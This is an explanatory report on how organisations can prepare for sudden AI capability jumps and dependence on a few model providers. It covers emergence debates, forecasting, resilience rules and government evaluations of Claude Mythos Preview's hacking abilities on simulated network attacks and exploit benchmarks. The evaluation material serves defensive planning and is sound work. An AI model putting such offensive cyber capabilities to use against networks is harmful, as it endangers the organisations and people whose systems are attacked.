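# Preparing organisations for emergent AI capabilities and provider concentration

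## The two risks and the terms needed to discuss them

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) face two kinds of rare and expensive event. A model may turn out to have an ability nobody planned for, or a model that many firms depend on may fail or go off the market. Preparing for these events is a branch of risk management that draws on both AI research and bank supervision, and people who know one of these fields often lack the vocabulary of the other.

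### Models, providers and user organisations

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), choosing the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own. Other people build on it, either by training it further on examples of one task (fine-tuning) or by giving it a written instruction (a prompt). Training one of the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while adapting an existing one costs far less. This difference in cost is a large part of why few companies make these models and very many use them.

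A provider is a company that supplies a foundation model to others, usually over the internet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. A user organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, is one that relies on a provider's model in its own work or products.

The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" more broadly. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name is a provider. A software company that builds a product on OpenAI's model is therefore both a provider under the Act (a "downstream provider") and a user organisation in the sense above. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer".

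A firm can get access to a model in three ways. It may use the provider directly, with its own software sending requests to the provider's computers. It may go through a cloud company that rents out computing power and also offers models; IBM's Watsonx, for instance, offers IBM's Granite models alongside others. Or it may buy software with a model built in. GitHub originally built its programming assistant Copilot on OpenAI's Codex model, so a firm whose programmers relied on that version depended on OpenAI even if nobody there had heard of Codex. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, points out that firms easily miss this last kind of dependency because AI often enters below the level at which they catalogue their services.

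### Emergent capability and concentration risk

An emergent capability is an ability that stronger models have and weaker ones lack, and that nobody predicted by extrapolating from earlier results. Steinhardt explains the idea with melting ice in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. A block of ice warmed from −10°C to −1°C stays solid, so someone who had only those readings would expect it to stay solid at +1°C.

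The standard example in AI is GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Users could give it a new task just by describing the task in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained the model for this ability or expected it to arise.

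"Capability jump" is the wider term and covers any gain in an ability well ahead of its recent trend, whatever the cause. A better training method can produce one without any threshold like the melting point of ice. A user organisation will usually not know whether a jump involved such a threshold.

Concentration risk is the risk of large losses that arises when many activities or firms depend on the same few suppliers. If every café in a town buys its bread from one bakery, a broken oven there leaves them all without bread at once. Each café owner may still have chosen sensibly, since the bakery may have been the best in town.

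*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes organisations that use a provider's AI as dependent on the provider's availability, pricing decisions, acceptable-use policies and timetable for retiring models. A provider can disrupt a user organisation through any of the last three even while the provider's computers run normally.

The size of the danger is debatable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a flaw at one of the three big providers could quickly reach every application built on its models, but it also gives two reasons to expect less than total failure. Each provider keeps several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. If most developers do have backups, an ordinary outage would do much less harm, though backups help less when the rival models share the flaw.

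### The origin of the pairing

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University summed up the significance of foundation models as emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Homogenisation means that people increasingly build AI for very different purposes by the same methods, which brings great leverage but also creates single points of failure.

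They traced both trends through thirty years of research:

- **Machine learning, from the 1990s.** Programmers stopped spelling out how to do a task and let an algorithm infer the method from examples. A single general algorithm could now serve many applications.
- **Deep learning, from about 2010.** The features that a system uses to make its predictions, which experts used to write by hand, now emerged in training. The same network designs spread from one application to the next.
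- **Foundation models, from about 2018.** Whole abilities emerge, such as in-context learning, and what the applications share is the model itself. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models.

The two trends make each other worse. Every adapted model inherits the flaws of the model it was built on, and nobody has a full list of those flaws because nobody designed that model's abilities one by one. Bommasani and colleagues called aggressive homogenisation under these conditions "risky business".

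Homogenisation and concentration risk overlap, but homogenisation concerns how similar the models are, while concentration concerns how few suppliers there are. A town with ten bakeries that all buy flour from one mill has many suppliers of bread but still has a single point of failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that even models from separate developers seem to process information in similar ways and so may share vulnerabilities. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives some reasons for this similarity: overlapping training data, near-identical designs, and the common practice of training smaller models on the outputs of a few leading ones.

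Steinhardt thought that Bommasani's group had picked the right two themes but had not followed them to their conclusions. Steinhardt reserved the term "emergence" for a qualitative change that comes from varying a quantity, and described behaviour that nobody explicitly constructed as the mark of a self-organising system. The narrower meaning of emergence matters more for planning, because it implies that new abilities may appear quickly once some threshold is passed. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for instance, emerged over only a thirtyfold increase in model size. Steinhardt expected more such surprises, and warned that an ability such as hacking might emerge too quickly for people to respond.

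Steinhardt saw homogenisation as a source of inertia. Once many systems rely on the same enormous body of training data, that data is hard to change, and even known faults stay in place. By Steinhardt's estimate, a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology.

The hacking forecast has held up well. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made it a practical concern in 2026, and in May, Shelby reports, the British financial authorities warned that the cyber abilities of leading models already exceeded those of a skilled human practitioner. The argument about inertia is plausible but has weaker evidence. The range of six months to five years comes from a few examples, and the examples of slow institutions come from the coronavirus pandemic and global warming, from which we can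 infer little about how fast a single firm can change its software.

### Why an ordinary risk register copes badly

Most large organisations keep a risk register, a table of things that could go wrong, each with a score for likelihood, a score for severity and the name of a person responsible. The scoring follows the usual definition of risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. In the simplest version one multiplies the two:

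expected yearly loss = probability in a year × loss if it happens

An event with a 1% annual chance and a £10 million cost then counts as £100,000 a year, and managers can rank it against everything else in the table.

The first difficulty is estimating the probability, because there are so few past cases. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends judging likelihood from factors such as expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts and public incident reports. An ability that no earlier model had has no past uses, and Bengio and colleagues find that incident reporting and monitoring are too sparse to show how well current practices reduce risk. If a manager can only say that the chance of the same £10 million event is between 0.1% and 10% a year, the expected annual loss is anywhere from £10,000 to £1 million, and the event's place in the ranking depends on which estimate the manager enters.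 NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either high or low, but a risk register has no good way of recording that.

The severity score has a different weakness in that it ignores what happens to other firms. Suppose a hundred firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing their AI model. If they all use unrelated suppliers, about one firm a year loses its model and the others carry on. If they all use the same supplier, all hundred lose it on the same day, once a century on average. Each firm's register contains the same entry in both cases. In the second case, the £10 million is probably also too low, since all hundred firms would be competing for spare capacity at rival providers and for contractors to help with the switch. Shelby describes this as a shared dependency that individual firms cannot see from their own position and cannot mitigate through their own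 controls.

Finally, the causes of these risks lie outside the firm, whereas a register is built on the assumption that somebody in the firm can make an event less likely. A user organisation has no say in what a provider's next model will be able to do, and cannot stop the provider from retiring the current one. NIST notes that the developer of a system may also not be open about how it assessed the risks, or may use measures that do not match its customer's. The user organisation can still limit the damage, and financial regulators have built a set of rules around doing so.

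### Trustworthy systems and services that survive

Shelby distinguishes two sets of rules that apply to AI in regulated firms. Assessors applying the first ask whether the AI system is trustworthy. Those applying the second assume the system will fail at some point and ask whether the service would continue.

Three texts dominate the first body. The first is the EU's AI Act, which aims to support innovation and ensure "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights", according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems, such as some used in policing or border control, to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The second text is ISO/IEC 42001, an international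 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures through which an organisation develops or uses AI responsibly (ISO, 2023). The third is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, under which organisations evaluate their systems for traits such as reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness.

The second body of rules is called operational resilience. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, introduced these rules through its *Operational Resilience Instrument 2021* (2021). They have applied to banks, larger insurers, payment companies and some other firms since March 2022, and two terms are central to them.

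An **important business service** is one whose interruption would seriously harm customers, the firm or the wider system. The FCA's legal definition is slightly narrower. It covers intolerable harm to clients and risks to the financial system, and includes damage to the firm only where that would lead to one of those.

An **impact tolerance** is the most disruption to such a service that a firm has decided it can accept. For example, a bank might accept up to four hours without payments. The firm must be able to stay within its tolerance under "severe but plausible" disruption, and must test whether it can. The version of these rules in the FCA's handbook, *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, includes the loss of a critical outside supplier among the scenarios firms should consider.

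One of Shelby's illustrations shows how a firm can pass the first test and fail the second. A bank has long used fixed rules to pick out suspicious payments, and replaces them with a machine-learning model. Suppose the model comes from an outside provider and an assessor finds nothing wrong with it. The model is accurate and fair, its documentation is complete, and trained staff review its alerts. But the bank has scrapped the old rules, so if the provider withdraws the model, the bank must either let payments through unchecked or stop them. Every finding in the assessor's report can still be correct when this happens. By contrast, a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a fully staffed call centre behind it, could lose its model and keep the service going.

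Shelby goes further and holds that a firm could meet every requirement of the trustworthiness rules and remain "wholly exposed" on resilience. This slightly overstates the gap. NIST's framework calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems, and under the European Commission's article on robustness, technical solutions "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A gap remains because the framework is voluntary, the backup plans are optional, and neither passage obliges a firm to show that a particular service would stay within a stated limit.

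Resilience rules were written for outages, so they miss **silent degradation**, a decline in the correctness of a model's output while the service still appears to be running. Shelby describes a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model keeps scoring every application on time and every availability measure looks normal, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new customers. A provider can also cause silent degradation by changing the model while the connection to it stays the same.

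An impact tolerance that counts only hours of downtime will not be breached in such a case. The definition in the FCA's rules measures disruption by time "in addition to any other relevant metrics", so a firm could also set a limit on wrong answers. Enforcing that limit is harder than setting it. As Shelby concedes, a firm can monitor a model it runs itself much more closely than one it reaches through a provider's interface, where the version may change without notice.

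The two risks are connected because worry about a capability can lead to a model's withdrawal, as with the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A user organisation can therefore lose a working model because of a capability the organisation had never used.

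## How far sudden capabilities can be predicted

If a provider might withdraw a model because of an unexpected capability, its customers will want to know how much warning to expect. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether sudden capabilities can be predicted, and much of the disagreement is about how to score tests.

### The evidence from 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea of emergence from Steinhardt and applied it to model size and training computation. It defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack.

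Researchers have identified emergent abilities from scaling curves, which plot test scores against training computation. An emergent ability appears as a line that stays close to random guessing across many model sizes and then climbs. Three-digit addition is a well-known case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Someone with only the first two scores would probably have greatly underestimated the third.

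Experts can also misjudge why a model fails. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the test without any major change of design, so the main thing GPT-3 had lacked was scale.

Some prompting techniques were emergent too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters, so someone who tried this on a small model would have concluded that it was useless.

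The particular thresholds are now of historical interest, and they were never fixed. Wei and colleagues pointed out that better training data could give a smaller model the same ability. In one of their examples, training a model to follow written instructions seemed to help only very large models, until another group got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

### The scoring objection

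Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in capability come from the scoring rule. A language model writes its answer in tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Many tests give a point only if every token is right, so an answer with four correct digits out of five scores the same as gibberish.

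Suppose the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens. If the errors are independent, then

probability that the whole answer is right = *p*^*L*

The same formula works for any task made of steps that must all succeed. With 20 steps it gives the following results:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole task is right |
|---|---|---|
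| 0.80 | 16 of 20 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 of 20 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 19.6 of 20 | 67% |

The middle column rises gently. The last column looks like a sudden new ability, although both describe the same models.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by counting wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, and the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, they found that the small models had been getting some answers right all along. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

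Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit for almost preferring the right option. The jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

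The scoring objection is convincing for arithmetic and probably for most of the original list, but some jumps seem to remain under a fairer scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same kind of rescoring on two large multiple-choice exams, with the Brier score among the measures. Performance still stayed flat until the model's general skill at predicting text passed a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

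### Why the practical problem remains

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, a firm that uses a model to process insurance claims would still need whole claims processed correctly, and 19 correct steps out of 20 may be worth nothing to it. From the top of the table to the bottom, accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of finishing the task, which is what the customer experiences, rises almost sixtyfold.

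The formula is also hard to use for forecasting because it requires the number of steps and the accuracy of each, and small errors in these can change the result greatly. On a 20-step task, a forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.95 per step when the next model achieves 0.98 will predict 36% success instead of 67%. On a 200-step task, the same forecaster will predict almost no successes, when the model will succeed about once in 57 attempts. Real steps are also not independent, and a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

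People who work with these models describe something similar. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved only incrementally in November 2025 but crossed "an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became feasible. In an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois also linked the feeling of sudden progress to reliability and falling error rates per step.

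A model may become useful to attackers before it is useful to ordinary users. A model that completes a 20-step task 12% of the time is too unreliable for a hospital. But someone trying to break into a computer network can often see at once whether an attempt has worked, and may lose little when it fails. At that success rate, 20 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success. A capability can therefore be dangerous even when the model scores poorly on reliability tests.

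### Telling the sources of surprise apart

A sudden rise in a score may be an artefact of the scoring. It may also reveal an ability that existing models already had but nobody had tested or managed to draw out. Or progress may have sped up.

Testers can check whether a sudden jump is a scoring artefact by re-marking the saved answers of several older models with partial credit. If the new scores rise smoothly and the latest model fits the same trend, the scoring rule produced the jump. The test also needs enough questions, because a model with a 1% success rate will more often than not get nothing right on a 50-question test, and the tester may then record the ability as absent.

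Evaluators can check whether an older model already had an ability by retesting it with a new method, such as a better prompt, more time to reason, access to software tools or a little extra training. If the model can now do the task, the earlier test understated its ability. A model that an organisation has relied on for a year can therefore become more capable in practice as soon as somebody publishes a better way of using it.

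Extra training makes this check harder to interpret. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that the first stage of training gives a model knowledge and the later stages let it use that knowledge. The later stages can add a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage, yet scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among downloadable models equally good at predicting text, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the leading downloadable models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%).

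But neither comparison shows that the ability was already present, since reinforcement learning may teach new skills as well as uncover existing ones. The amount of extra training needed is a rough guide to how much of the ability was there before. If a few dozen examples are enough, the model probably had most of it already.

To test statistically whether a trend has really changed, analysts can fit a straight line and a bent line to the same results and see which better predicts results left out of the fitting. It is best to use several measures, because a break in one may be a quirk of that measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found a speed-up on three of four measures at about the time that models began to reason at length before answering. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth, a test in which a model has only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools.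 Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not concentrated on such conditions. The speed-up may therefore have been real but not extended to some kinds of work.

### Forecasting an ability during training

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to predict an emergent ability. The ability comes from induction heads, small parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Harbour Street" and "Harbour" comes up again, an induction head makes "Street" a more likely next word.

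This depends on another part of the model, the previous-token head, which records the word that came before each word. The induction head can then find the word that follows "Harbour" and copy it. The previous-token head forms first, so Howe used its appearance as the warning signal.

Howe trained 30 very small models on an artificial language, varying only the random numbers that training began with. The models acquired the copying ability between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The signal appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, which was about 15% of the training up to the point when the ability appeared. It also predicted the order in which the models would acquire the ability almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). A rule based on the model's overall prediction error predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it was mostly detecting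 the ability as it arrived.

An alarm that always goes off would also have caught all 30, so Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn to copy, ten because their training text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer and an induction head needs two. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. It predicted the arrival time within a 300-step window for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs in a new artificial language.

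The next experiments were designed to break the rule, and they did. In a language where knowing the previous word was useful for other reasons, the previous-token head formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, a false alarm each time. Howe fixed this by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The combined signal gave no false alarms and a median warning of 1,900 steps.

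Howe then halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and the gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. A fixed 975-step forecast would therefore have been wrong. The ratio stayed roughly constant, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. This rule held in all five runs of a further blind test.

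These are good results, although zero false alarms in 33 blocked runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The larger difficulty is applying the method elsewhere, because Howe studied one ability in tiny models, and researchers already knew its precursor. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows of one. In earlier experiments, Howe tried an alarm that did not depend on knowing the mechanism. It seemed to warn far in advance, but in a confirmation test it went off in runs where the ability never appeared.

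A leading developer also trains its largest model only once, so it doesn't have 30 runs for calibrating an alarm or blocked copies for checking false alarms. Howe suggests developers could build blocked runs at larger scales. Even then, the alarm might give little notice. If the same proportion held for a large model, which nobody has shown, the alarm would go off on about day 51 of training for an ability that arrived on day 60.

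User organisations cannot run such an alarm, because it needs repeated measurements from inside the model during training and they receive only the finished product. They could benefit only if the provider told them what it found.

### A smooth trend that changed slope

Average progress looks safer to forecast. The usual example is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first and longest stage of training, so lower is better. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text it had not seen, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

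OpenAI published its own record in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wanted developers to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, and considered this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

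*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes data on 13 models, all measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a line with one bend to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have expected a fall of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the new rate it takes about eight months.

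The reason for the bend is in dispute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, using research that had accumulated in the meantime. This fits the record quite well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so the "slow" period was mostly a standstill. The same post reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Its author doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. If gw is right, the steep fall may ease once OpenAI has caught up, but it may continue if AI is now speeding up the research itself.

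Loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly moved, because the gains came from later training and longer reasoning. The opposite seems to have happened in 2026, when the trend in loss bent but two capability indices showed no matching bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

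### What can and cannot be forecast

Average progress is predictable enough to plan with, if the plan allows for changes in the rate of progress. METR (2026) tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and a revised set of tasks gave the same figure when METR combined it with the older results for early models. The trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included, and METR had to estimate the human time for most of the longest ones.

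Organisations can only partly predict when a given task will become feasible. Suppose the best models can do two-hour tasks and a firm cares about one that takes eight hours. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the wait is 14 months. But it is 21 months if models handle only half the usual length of task in this kind of work, and seven if they handle twice the usual length. The firm can narrow the range by running its own task on each new model and giving partial credit, since the number of correct steps will often rise before the first complete success. It should be less confident in dates predicted from a general measure such as loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

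Nobody can yet say which harmful use will come first. That depends on what the model can do, who wants to misuse it, how well the targets defend themselves and the consequences of a failed attempt. Testers can look only for harms that somebody has thought of, and Wei and colleagues observed that we probably do not know the full range of tasks that models can perform. Steinhardt correctly warned about hacking, but he gave no date and did not rank it against other dangers. An organisation can list plausible harms and prepare for several of them, but it has no sound basis for predicting the order in which they will occur.

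## Watching for a capability jump from outside the laboratory

An organisation that has listed the harms it fears still needs to notice when one becomes possible. It has no access to training runs, so it has to rely on what developers and testers publish and on its own tests of the models it can buy.

### A monitoring routine

The organisation first chooses a few abilities to watch for that would change its own risks. For each candidate, managers can ask what they would do differently if a model had that ability tomorrow. A regional bank would rebuild parts of its network if models could break into weakly defended networks unaided, and would stop identifying customers by voice if models could imitate customers over the phone. It has no reason to watch for models that prove better theorems, because it would do nothing differently if they appeared.

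Each ability needs at least two indicators from different sources, because any single test may be badly built or out of date. For each indicator, the bank then sets a trigger, which is an observable result that obliges it to take a specific action. An example is "If any model completes a simulated attack on a company network, even once, the head of security starts the network upgrade within ten working days." "Act if AI hacking improves significantly" is too vague, because two managers could read the same news and disagree about whether it had happened. The head of security also needs a deputy, and the board needs to approve the budget in advance so that an argument about money doesn't hold up the upgrade.

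Someone should go through the whole list after every major model release and also at fixed intervals, say quarterly, because abilities can change between releases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got clearly better results from one model when it tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model). AISI concludes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a jump does not always require a new model.

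Developers also have models that outsiders cannot test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic chart that includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best released model. A few months without a notable release are therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed.

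### What testers found in Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented jump so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it gave access only to selected partners, who would use the model to secure software under Project Glasswing.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these hacking skills. They followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. A bank that watched only for AI products designed for hacking would have missed them. But a skill can be predictable even if nobody aimed for it. AISI had recorded fast progress in hacking since 2023, so the surprise was mostly the size of the jump.

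AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Capturing the network takes 32 linked steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts.

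The number of complete attacks went from zero to three, but the average number of steps rose less abruptly, from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, to 22 for Mythos Preview. There was a similar early sign with exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a software flaw. Opus 4.6 had managed to build them for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Even two successes meant that the ability had begun to appear, which is why the bank's trigger above includes the words "even once".

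These results could overstate or understate what the model can do. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended company. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and a determined attacker could use more.

The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed every time. Ten attempts is a small sample, so 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The result on Cooling Tower and the number of steps completed are better evidence of improvement than the change from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones.

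AISI also measures task length as METR does, but for hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin. AISI cannot tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

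### The dispute over the size of the jump

To put a number on the jump, researchers used a capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI builds its index with a statistical model that estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each test is at the same time. A model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests, and a test counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. In the usual form of such a calculation,

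expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The formula also explains why a test stops being informative when models get too good at it, which researchers call saturation. With *a* = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%. If both models become four units more capable, the gap between them is still two units, but they score 98.2% and 99.8%, and a few faulty questions would be enough to hide the difference.

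Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied the method to about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Sceptics had reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was special. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and no wave of cyberattacks followed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI found the two models to be at a similar level, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

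Epoch AI replies that many of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received on 7 April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also saturated, so even the stronger version could have looked similar to GPT-5.5 on them.

Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, arrived in May. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, reported that Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of them. Only one other model on the scoreboard gained full control on any, succeeding on two with the help of its tester's own software. In ExploitGym, a collection of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic published the report and ran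 its own models on both tests, but the academics who built ExploitBench verified the ExploitBench results.

The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of that skill alone. Project Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws after April, but they also had up to $100 million of free model use, and earlier models might have found the same flaws on that budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than those tools had. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

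Nobody has therefore shown that the sceptics were wrong about finding flaws. The case for a jump in exploits is strong, but the size of the jump is uncertain, and the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5. Better exploits give a bank less time to install a security update after a flaw becomes public.

### Comparing the indicators

A general capability index would have been a poor way to detect this jump. Epoch AI's general index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A straight line fits all thirteen record-setting models from then until June 2026 to within little more than two points, or about two months of progress. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had given Mythos Preview no official score. The models that did have scores looked ordinary. The uncertainty in a single model's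 score is also large compared with the jumps that matter. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is about six points wide, or five months of progress.

Anthropic had its own version of the index, with many private tests. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document of test results published with the model, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the bend in the trend line. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, scored within about a point of the old trend.

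Some critics object to indices altogether. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement. Stating a lead in months avoids part of this problem, but the figure is only as meaningful as the trend line used to calculate it.

The main alternatives differ in how early they can give notice:

| Indicator | Lead time | Cost to the organisation | Main weakness |
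|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Usually none; scores may come weeks or months after release | Free | An average can hide a jump in one skill |
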